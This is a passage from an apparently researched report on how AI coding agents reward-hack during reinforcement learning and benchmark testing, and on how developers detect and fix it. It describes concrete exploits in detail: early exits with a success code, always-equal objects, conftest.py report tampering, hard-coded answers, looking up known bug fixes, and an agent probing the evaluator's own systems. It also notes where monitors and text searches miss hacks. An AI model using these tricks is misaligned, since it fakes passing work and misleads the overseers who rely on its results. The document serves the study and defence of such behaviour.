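- The agent wrote stubs instead of working functions where the tests checked little. In one task, the tests expected a genetic algorithm to report a fitness of zero, so the agent made every fitness zero.
- It changed code that the tests relied on, which got around a ban on editing the tests themselves.
- It decompiled a reference solution that someone had left in the task by mistake, and copied it.
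- It replaced pandas, a standard data library, with a local imitation that made the tests pass.
- It wrote a program that read the test file while running and returned the values the tests expected.

These narrow hacks often caused smaller spikes in the monitor's flags, and they are easier to miss. Someone who reads 20 random attempts has a 99 per cent chance of seeing a hack that appears in a fifth of attempts, but only a 2 per cent chance of seeing one that appears in one attempt per 1,000. The published list of narrow hacks is therefore probably incomplete.

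In a separate experiment, the researchers told an agent not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. The share of cheating solutions rose steadily during training. The researchers counted a solution as cheating only if it stopped passing when they undid its changes to the tests. They chose this measure because editing the tests was the exploit the agent learnt most easily. The measure tracks the spread of that one exploit well, but it can't be used to work out the exploit's share of all the hacking.

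### The same three hacks, with different results

Researchers can measure shares more easily if they decide in advance which hacks will work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied whether models that learn to cheat on code then misbehave in other ways. Their environments allowed three hacks:

- **Early exit:** the program stops the tests with a success code.
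- **Always-equal object:** the program returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- **Altered report:** the agent adds a configuration file, conftest.py, which the testing program loads automatically and which changes failures to passes.

The researchers described the hacks in some models' instructions and trained other models on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that mentioned the hacks.

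In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. When the instructions described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learnt to hack under most settings of the penalty for drift. When the models knew the hacks only from documents, both Olmo models learnt to use them but neither GPT-OSS model did. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on the documents hacked extremely rarely unless prompted to. The published curves combine the three hacks into one rate, so they show that hacking spread but not whether one hack was responsible.

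Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide that breakdown for another four models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained each model for 500 steps on hard programming problems, using tests on which all three hacks could work. They then scored the programs with a stricter evaluator on which none of the hacks could work. A program counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the hacks, passed the ordinary tests and failed the stricter evaluator.

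When the instructions described the hacks, almost all the passing programs were hacks, and most used the early exit. When the models learnt from documents instead, the main hack varied by model. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly used the early exit, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adopted it later and less often. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered the test report.

The size of the reward can't explain this difference, because every successful hack earned the same reward under the same tests. The cause must be what each model was inclined to try, how reliably it could carry out each hack, or chance. The researchers offered only three general-purpose hacks, so a model that settled on one of them is weaker evidence of concentration than if it had 300 to choose from. The list was also incomplete, because the Qwen models passed some of the strict tests by writing the expected answers into their programs.

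### Why one hack crowds out the others

Like the strings that fool AI judges, a coding exploit spreads only if the model already tries it sometimes. Suppose each behaviour has a score z and the model chooses it with a probability p proportional to e^z. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the average change in a behaviour's score at each step is

η · p · (r − r̄),

where r is the reward for that behaviour, r̄ is the average reward over all attempts, and η sets the size of the step. Because of the factor p, a behaviour that appears twice as often gets twice the push, even if its reward is no higher.

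In the following example, two exploits always pass, everything else the model tries always fails, and η is 10.

| Step | Exploit A | Exploit B | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 2.5% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 5.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Exploit A starts out twice as common as exploit B and ends up 23 times as common, accounting for 96 per cent of the false passes, although B is just as effective. B spreads at first because it scores higher than failed attempts, but it loses ground once A is common. If B had started at 2 per cent and A at 1 per cent, B would have dominated. An honest solution that started at 1 per cent would have fared no better than B did, because the reward doesn't distinguish it from an exploit.

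Exploit A dominates at step 5 only because it was more common at the start. Both exploits earn the same reward, so heavy tails don't explain A's dominance. An investigator who looked only at step 5 might wrongly conclude that A was a far more powerful exploit.

That early lead can be luck. If two exploits each appear in one attempt per 1,000, and each training step uses 256 attempts, each exploit appears in about 23 per cent of steps. Whichever happens to appear first is reinforced before the other has received any reward.

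Exploits that work on many tasks have a more lasting advantage. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts try exit(0), which works on every task, and another 1 per cent try to decompile a leftover solution, which exists in only one task in 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts, exit(0) would earn about 100 rewards and decompiling about 0.1. This may be why the two hacks that spread through OpenAI's training run didn't depend on a flaw in a particular task.

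### Common hacks and rare ones

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly tested the effect of starting frequency, though on writing instead of code. The company, which builds tools for training AI, had a small Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word in the table had its own training run.

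| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Rare words also spread, but they took longer. "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7 per cent of stories by step 100. In an earlier run that rewarded several words at once, the words most closely linked to ancient forests spread fastest. The starting percentages match 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 stories out of 640, so the figures for the three rarest words may be based on very few examples.

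The pattern is less regular in code. *SimHack*, based on 325 training runs on programming problems, defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts hack. A model that hacked more at the beginning sometimes took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Generating more attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems came later.

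With one of the loopholes in those runs, a rare exploit overtook more common errors. The instructions included a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing these alone. At first, most of the undeserved passes came from incorrect programs that happened to get the examples right. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually dominated. For instance, one program for a grid-colouring problem returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

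The error therefore changed during training from many unrelated mistakes to one repeated strategy. This is probably because an accidental pass on one problem teaches the model little that helps with the next, whereas copying the example answers works wherever they are visible. If so, a snapshot from early training could show many unrelated mistakes even if the run ends with one dominant exploit.

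### How a hack spreads beyond its original tasks

A coding agent's habit can spread to tasks where nothing rewards it, even when the training environments have many unrelated flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced this to environments whose instructions did mention one. When it later reviewed its training environments, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems that included hackable rewards, broken tasks and faulty configurations.

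The exploit may change as it spreads. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learnt to override the program that checked their answers, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, they instead wrote the visible test answers into their code. This behaviour rose from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Blocking the override wouldn't have stopped models from writing in the answers, so these are two exploits if we group exploits by whether one fix would stop them. But the same training produced both, and changing it might prevent both.

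Agents can also pick up hacks from each other's code. Hu and colleagues gave new agents a task and ten passing programs from other tasks. A model that had learned to hack wrote the examples. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed hack in 85 per cent of its programs when the examples came from the model that altered test reports, but in only 19 per cent when they came from a model that used the early exit. Altering test reports therefore spread more easily by imitation, although it had dominated in fewer training runs. The researchers suggest that the configuration file looks like a reusable test setup, while a bare exit command looks irrelevant to the task. GPT-5.5 copied either kind of hack in less than 1 per cent of its programs.

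### A case where training did not concentrate the hacks

The non-profit research group EleutherAI had trouble getting hacks to spread at all. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, each of which worked only with its own flawed checker. Qwen 3 models learnt to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between scores from the flawed checkers and a secure one, but much of that gap came from genuine but incorrect solutions that passed weak tests.

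The argument about breadth predicts this. If the 26 types are equally common, an exploit that works on only one type of checker fails on about 96 per cent of the problems, so it earns little reinforcement. But EleutherAI suspects that the choice of model mattered more. After training on examples of some exploits, GPT-OSS models used other exploits unprompted much more often than Qwen models did. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with 26 narrow exploits and once with a single exploit that works on every problem.

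### What records of early training could show

An exploit that dominates at the end of training might have had an early lead, or it might have been far more useful than other exploits from the start. Every pass earns the same reward, so a more useful exploit works more reliably or on more tasks. A few exploits could work on almost every task while most work on only one or two. The hacks that Baker and colleagues describe look like this, but we can't tell from a list of types how much of the final pattern came from breadth and how much from an early lead.

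To separate the two, developers would need to record each type of exploit separately from the first step, and collect four kinds of data:

- **Starting rates.** A large sample from the untrained model would show which exploits had a head start.
- **Success rates.** Developers could insert each exploit into a random sample of tasks and count how often it passes. If the eventual winner passes no more often than its rivals, its success can't be due to breadth.
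- **Repeated runs.** If the same exploit wins whatever the random seed, it probably has a lasting advantage. If the winner changes, chance early in training matters.
- **Runs without the winner.** If developers block the leading exploit and restart from the same point, an equally useful rival should soon earn a similar score. A much lower score would suggest that the original exploit really was exceptional.

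Lyu and colleagues ran the last of these tests on AI judges, and another string soon took over. Published work on coding agents rarely includes such data. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after further training and found more gaming in every pair, especially on coding tasks. But a before-and-after comparison can't show which exploit appeared first, and the paper leaves open whether the increase is sudden or smooth.

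A later experiment by EleutherAI shows what early records might look like. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b to imitate examples of some exploits and tracked its use of others. At the first checkpoint, they found two exploits of different types in about 10,000 attempts. Four other types, which generally required more complicated code, did not appear until at least checkpoint 25. The experiment can't show how exploits compete because it trained the model by imitation instead of rewards, but it does show that some exploits become available much earlier than others.

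Early exploits may also be hard to recognise. At checkpoint 15, the model's written reasoning contained no mention of cheating or bypassing anything in 62.5 per cent of the 56 successful exploits. At checkpoint 44, the same was true of 16.7 per cent of 192. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental. A monitor that searches only for deliberate cheating could therefore miss the first successes, which determine which exploit gains an early advantage.

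## Coding agents under test: hacks cluster by task

Testing a finished model doesn't update it, so reinforcement can't spread an exploit as it does in training, but hacks still cluster. On some benchmarks, most hacks occur on a few tasks, often because the agent can see the scoring code or because the tests reject honest solutions. On others, one exploit works on hundreds of tasks.

### A task that o3 hacked every time

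METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small set of research engineering tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, the model hacked in every run.

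In that task, the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The scorer times the script and checks that the resulting model closely matches a reference model. An agent can therefore copy the reference model and skip the training.

We can roughly estimate the fine-tuning task's share of the RE-Bench hacks. RE-Bench has seven tasks, but METR left one out because it was unclear what would count as hacking there. If METR ran the other six equally often, the fine-tuning task made up a sixth of the runs and about 55 per cent of the hacks. If it made up only a tenth of the runs, that share would be 33 per cent.

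METR's search may have made the hacks look more concentrated than they were. On RE-Bench, it read every run only for the three groups of tasks where unusually high scores had already led it to a hack. Many attempted hacks fail and produce ordinary scores, so METR could have missed failed attempts on the other tasks. On HCAST it used an AI monitor instead, so the two rates behind the 43-fold difference came from different detection methods.

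METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the agent with different software on the two benchmarks.

Changing the instructions made little difference. METR gave o3 the fine-tuning task 20 times with each of five prompts and checked whether its first response described a plan to hack. In the results that Rogero reproduces, o3 described such a plan in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when told not to cheat, 70 per cent when told not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when asked to use methods that the task's designer probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

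The exploits varied more than the tasks did, and no single fix would have stopped all three of the following. In one task, o3 found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and returned it. In another, it redefined the equality test so that every comparison succeeded. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

Some of the hacks METR counted couldn't have raised a score. In a task about programming contests, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to find. METR counted these attempts because o3 might have learnt the habit in training. A count that includes such attempts is evidence of the model's tendencies, but it can't be used to work out how much each kind of hack contributed to the error in the score.

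### Tasks with no honest way to pass

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. For example, one problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for one input the tests accepted only 20250126 and 1, a pair that a program written to solve the problem would almost never produce.

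The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of attempts.

| Problems | Attempts | Hard-coded answers | Edited tests | Heuristic solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 435 | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| Ambiguous | 27 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Gabor and colleagues count editing the tests and hard-coding as reward hacking. By that definition, nine of the 14 hacks occurred on the nine ambiguous problems, which made up only 6 per cent of the set. Thirteen of the 14 were hard-coding, so one type of exploit also dominates.

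Gabor and colleagues also found heuristic solutions, which they call misaligned but not reward hacking. A typical one tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, because 0 was usually right. Including these solutions brings the total to 48 cases and lowers the share of hard-coding to 27 per cent and that of the ambiguous problems to 25 per cent. Claude Code wrote 32 of the 34 heuristic solutions, so the result also depends heavily on which agents the researchers chose.

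Most of these attempts failed even the visible tests and earned nothing. To find the error in the score, we have to count only the undeserved passes. The researchers had held back up to ten tests per problem, and their results allow this for Claude Code on the 145 ordinary problems. It passed the visible tests on 70 problems (48.3 per cent), but only 61 of those solutions (42.1 per cent) were honest and also passed the hidden tests. The error of 6.2 points came from nine problems:

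- six heuristic solutions, three of which passed the hidden tests too
- two honest attempts that failed a hidden test
- one program with hard-coded answers.

Hard-coding therefore caused only a ninth of this error. Heuristics caused two-thirds, but a heuristic usually exploits a gap in the tests for one particular problem, so blocking one might not stop the others. The counts are small, and another run could easily give a different split.

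The ambiguous problems can also make scores too low, because their tests may reject a valid answer from an honest agent. A hard-coded answer may then bring the score closer to what a correct program should have earned. Hard-coding still isn't a good solution, but removing every hack from such a benchmark won't necessarily make its scores accurate.

Very hard tasks can have much the same effect as impossible ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode. Agents on this benchmark have to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*). Rogero describes various elaborate ways Opus 4.6 tried to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. In another example from METR's report, an agent tried to make its new program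 secretly run the original one and return its answers (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026).

These rates don't apply to easier work. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 per cent of the apparently successful runs on the longest tasks in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) involved cheating. AI companies usually report lower rates than the 80 per cent on MirrorCode. 80,000 Hours attributes this difference to cheating becoming so common only when tasks are very difficult or impossible.

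A broken task can also lead to new exploits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but it triggered a security alert.

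### A benchmark without a dominant exploit

Hacks are spread more evenly when every task offers several shortcuts and can also be solved honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman tested 13 models on four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating computer logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Hack rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

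Each model attempted the same number of tasks from each family, so we can add up the published rates to compare families. Tasks that involve speeding up a program account for 31 per cent of the hacks, and data pipeline tasks, which have the fewest, account for 18 per cent. An even split would give each family 25 per cent. Hack rates vary much more between models than between task families. Five models, all trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason at length, account for about four-fifths of the hacks.

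The most common type was sequence manipulation, in which an agent skips a required step and fakes its result. It made up 31 per cent of the hacks, so no type accounted for half. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures. The second most common type is unclear, because the main text lists leakage, such as reading a file that contains the answers, at 24 per cent, while a figure caption lists tampering with the evaluation, at 19 per cent.

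The most common type of hack also varied between models. It was tampering for o3, sequence manipulation for o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and leakage for GPT-4o, which rarely hacked.

Thaman's tests of four defences give better evidence about causes, because they show how much hacking remained after each change.

| Defence | Hack rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Protect the grader and check formats strictly | 3.8% | 41.5% |
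| Remove access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Randomise file names or add markers that must carry through | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

No single defence removed even half of the hacking, which suggests that no one weakness caused most of it. The four separate reductions add up to 131 per cent, so some hacks must have been stopped by more than one defence. Each defence is a group of related changes, so even the 41.5 per cent reduction probably covers several distinct exploits.

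Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found hacking across many kinds of task. They built eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, an agent short of its sales target could reach it by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. Every frontier model they tested hacked in most of the eight settings. Average hacking rates were highest in the sales task, a set of easy programming problems with one wrong test, and multiple-choice questions where the model was told which wrong answer would score well. The ranking of settings differed between models. Each setting was designed around one exploit, so the results can't show which exploit a model would use if several were available.

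### One exploit across hundreds of tasks

SWE-bench Pro shows the opposite pattern from the fine-tuning task on RE-Bench. Its tasks come from real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with internet access can often look up the fix. Cursor's audit found that 63 per cent of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max came from a known fix. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the audit traced the fix to the public web in 57 per cent of the 731 runs and to the project's stored history in 9 per cent.

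If no run used both routes, web lookup accounts for 86 per cent of these cases. So one type of exploit dominates, though each run accounts for at most about 0.14 per cent of the benchmark score.

Cursor then removed the stored history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the tests again. The score of Opus 4.8 Max fell 14.1 points, from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Solutions that the audit traced to a known fix had supplied about 55 of the original 87.1 points, so roughly three-quarters of those points remained without access to the fixes. The model could apparently have fixed many of these bugs by itself but looked up the answers anyway.

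The 14.1-point drop in the rerun is a better estimate of how far the score overstated the agent's ability than the audit's 63 per cent, which describes how the agent worked. The estimate is inexact because blocking the internet can also make honest work harder, and the agent may have found other exploits during the rerun. Cursor also changed both kinds of access at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from blocking web lookup.

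Cursor sells coding tools and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. But it reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later project history from the files that agents receive, which blocks the less common exploit.

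### When a few tasks change the headline result

An average limits the effect of any one task, but some benchmarks summarise their results differently. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A few false passes on long tasks can change this estimate greatly.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 95 take a person up to four hours and five take eight hours or more. A model that honestly solves the first 95 and fails the other five has a time horizon between four and eight hours. If it cheats on the last five and the evaluators count those passes, its average score rises by only five points, from 95 to 100. But it now has no failures, so the results no longer put an upper limit on its time horizon.

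METR (2026) found something similar when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

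METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval in the second row. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR usually does, may also understate the ability of a model that could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, as Cursor's rerun suggests Opus 4.8 Max could.

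GPT-5.6 Sol used more than one exploit. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's summary doesn't count the attempts by task or exploit, so we can't tell whether one method accounted for most of them. The sensitivity of the result depends on where the cheating happened, not on how many exploits the model used.

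### Long programs and many small failures

Some of the gap between test results and working software may not involve any recognisable trick. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. In a database task, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while the hidden tests required both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

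Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, regardless of the model. The gap grew with the size of the system. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that need more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this growth to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. If each feature has its own visible tests, the number of tests grows tenfold while the number of pairs grows 110-fold. An agent can therefore make every feature work separately and still leave hundreds of faults in how they work together. These faults would be a diffuse error, since each would need a different repair.

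The same benchmark also produced a clear single exploit. An agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected results. Such a table has no entries for new inputs, so it can pass every visible test and fail every hidden one. A gap near 100 points between visible and hidden test scores therefore probably has one main cause, while a gap of 10 or 20 points could easily come from many separate faults.

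The researchers don't report how much each kind of failure contributed to the total gap. They also treat any positive gap as reward hacking, although honestly written code that passes simple tests often has bugs that appear when its parts have to work together. The gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate the software's quality, but it can't separate cheating from ordinary mistakes.

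### Do stronger models hack more?

The answer differs from one benchmark to the next.

| Source | Measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Drop in score after blocking access to known fixes | Larger in newer Claude models, with no such rise in GPT models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller in stronger models |
| Gabor and colleagues | Share of attempts with explicit hacking | Fell with capability in Anthropic's reasoning models, with no clear trend over time across all models |
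| AISI | Share of cybersecurity runs with an attempt to cheat | No clear trend |

Rogero also cites *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of deliberately impossible coding tasks. More capable models generally hacked more on it, with Claude models as the exception.

Training seems to matter at least as much as capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, 88.5 and 87.9 per cent, but on the standard tasks Opus never hacked and o3 hacked 11.8 per cent of the time. The institute's results, reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, are less extreme. Over 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.4, cheated 12.6 per cent of the time.

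Part of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty. Suppose a model hacks on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly and on none of the others. If it can solve 40 per cent of a benchmark, it hacks on 30 per cent of the tasks. A stronger model with the same habit that can solve 90 per cent hacks on only 5 per cent. On a harder benchmark, where the stronger model can also solve only 40 per cent, it hacks on 30 per cent too. Gabor and colleagues warn that, in their own results, hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming less common.

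Thaman tested this by making the honest work harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. Successful honest solutions then typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's hack rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 per cent. Sonnet's increase could be due to chance, but none of the 13 models hacked less on the harder tasks.

Honest mistakes can also hide a trend. Weaker models probably write more bugs that only *SpecBench*'s hidden tests expose, so the gap would shrink as models improved even if they cheated just as often.

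The same model can also hack more when it reasons for longer. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages. Blocking access to known fixes lowered its score by 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lower levels, but by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction. All six models they compared hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also hacked less in at least one setting when it reasoned for longer.

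## Finding and fixing hacks under each pattern

Finding and fixing one dominant exploit takes different methods from finding and fixing many small errors. If one exploit produces an enormous score, reading the highest-scoring runs will usually reveal it, and one patch may remove most of the error. If thousands of answers each score slightly too high, no single run looks wrong, and the fix has to change how all of them are scored. Many real cases are harder than either, because the score has a maximum or because the agent finds another exploit after the patch.

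### Reading the highest-scoring runs

METR used two methods to look for hacking in its tests of o3. On RE-Bench, where an exploit can produce an impossibly high score, its staff looked for unusual scores and read those runs. On HCAST, many tasks are pass-or-fail and no score can exceed 1, so a false pass gets the same score as a genuine one. For those tests, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the runs and report suspected cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

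METR compared the methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both found the same two hacks. Only the AI monitor found another two, and only the search for high scores found a fifth.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both methods missed. The monitor caught two of the three hacks that had high scores. If it catches two-thirds of all hacks, the four it found imply a total of six, one of which neither method detected. With counts this small, the true total could easily be much higher. The estimate also assumes the two methods miss hacks independently, but some hacks are probably hard for both to detect. METR warns that it may have found far fewer hacks than there were.

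Searching for high scores misses every hack that fails. METR found many more examples when it read all the runs on the tasks where it had already seen hacking. Rogero describes a similar case from Anthropic, which found 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answers to BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Only two attempts succeeded, so a search for high scores would have found at most two of the 18. The other 16 did not raise the benchmark score, but they are evidence of what the model is inclined to do.

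A successful exploit doesn't always produce an extreme score. The Q*bert network's scores of nearly a million stood out immediately, but the CoastRunners boat scored only 20 per cent higher than human players, so a search for extreme scores could easily have missed it.

### Finding hacks when the score has a maximum

When false and genuine passes earn the same score, an investigator has to examine how the agent got its result. METR tried this on o3's private reasoning, which only OpenAI could see. METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI sent back the 15 cases the classifier rated most suspicious and ten random others. METR confirmed by hand that the flagged reasoning discussed reward hacking. The classifier was therefore reliable on its top-rated cases, but ten random cases are too few to estimate how many hacks it missed. Even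 if all ten were clean, up to a quarter of the remaining queries could have contained hacks.

Once someone has identified a common exploit, a text search can count it much more easily, as Baker and colleagues did with the two hacks that spread through an OpenAI training run. But a text search finds only the wording it is given. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) counts phrases such as "git log --all", a command that lists a project's recorded history, to measure how often a model in training tried to look up future bug fixes. This count would miss an agent that used a different command.

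*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists at least eight groups of such commands. Some fetch the fix over the internet, and others read it from files left on the agent's machine. Programmers use many of the same commands in ordinary work, so searching for all of them would also flag honest runs. In an example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent searched a project's history for the number of a proposed change connected with the fix. That search could leak the answer only if the agent's copy of the project included later changes, so the same command can be a hack in one environment and ordinary research in another.

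Monitors may also become less reliable as models change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow monitoring are weakening.

### Measuring a bias that no single answer reveals

An investigator has to average over many answers to find a diffuse bias. Suppose a flattering opening adds 0.05 points to a rating, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 across answers. An investigator who compares flattering answers with unrelated plain ones needs about 6,300 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

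Paired edits, which change only the opening of each answer, are much more efficient because the rest of the answer cancels out. If the change in rating has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 125 pairs are enough. OpenAI's goblin audit was a looser version that compared answers to the same task without editing them.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,203 pairs of answers for testing reward models. Each pair contains a good answer and a "hacked" one with a particular kind of flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing step in the argument. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping the length and structure the same. The hacked answers were on average only about 1 per cent longer, so length can't explain much of the result. The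 other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, but each had its own weak points. In pairs where the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2 failed to prefer the good answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2. A single average over all the flaws would hide this difference, so the audit has to report each flaw separately.

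Paired edits measure how strongly a rating responds to a feature, but not how much of that feature training will add. To find the largest contribution, we need both numbers. A regression can estimate the response to several features at once:

rating = a + b₁ × words + b₂ × headings + b₃ × confident phrases + c × true quality + noise.

Suppose each word adds 0.003 points to an answer's rating, each heading 0.05 and each confident phrase 0.1. If training makes the average answer 100 words longer and adds two headings and one confident phrase, the rating rises by 0.3 points from length, 0.1 from the headings and 0.1 from the confident phrase. Length accounts for 60 per cent of the undeserved gain, even though one word adds much less than one heading.

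The formula includes true quality because longer answers often contain more useful detail. Without that term, the regression would count the reward earned by that detail as length bias. A regression can't separate the effects of features that always occur together, so an investigator still needs paired edits for those.

Length-adjusted scores similarly estimate how an answer would have scored at a standard length. This adjustment can correct a diffuse bias, but it can also raise the score of a single exploit, as it did for the short, fixed reply on AlpacaEval 2.0.

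### How much one patch removes

If errors have a Pareto tail with index α, we can calculate how far the largest one is likely to exceed the second-largest. Suppose the second-largest error is y. The largest is then a Pareto value that we already know to be above y, and the probability that it also exceeds r times y is

P(Y > ry) / P(Y > y) = (m/ry)^α / (m/y)^α = r^(−α).

y and the minimum value m cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on the scale of the errors or on how many there are. The median ratio of the largest error to the second-largest is 2^(1/α). When α is 1, the largest error is more than twice the second-largest half the time, and more than ten times as large one time in ten. When α is 2, the median ratio is 1.41. So the second-largest error is often worth fixing too, even when the tail is heavy enough to make the average error infinite.

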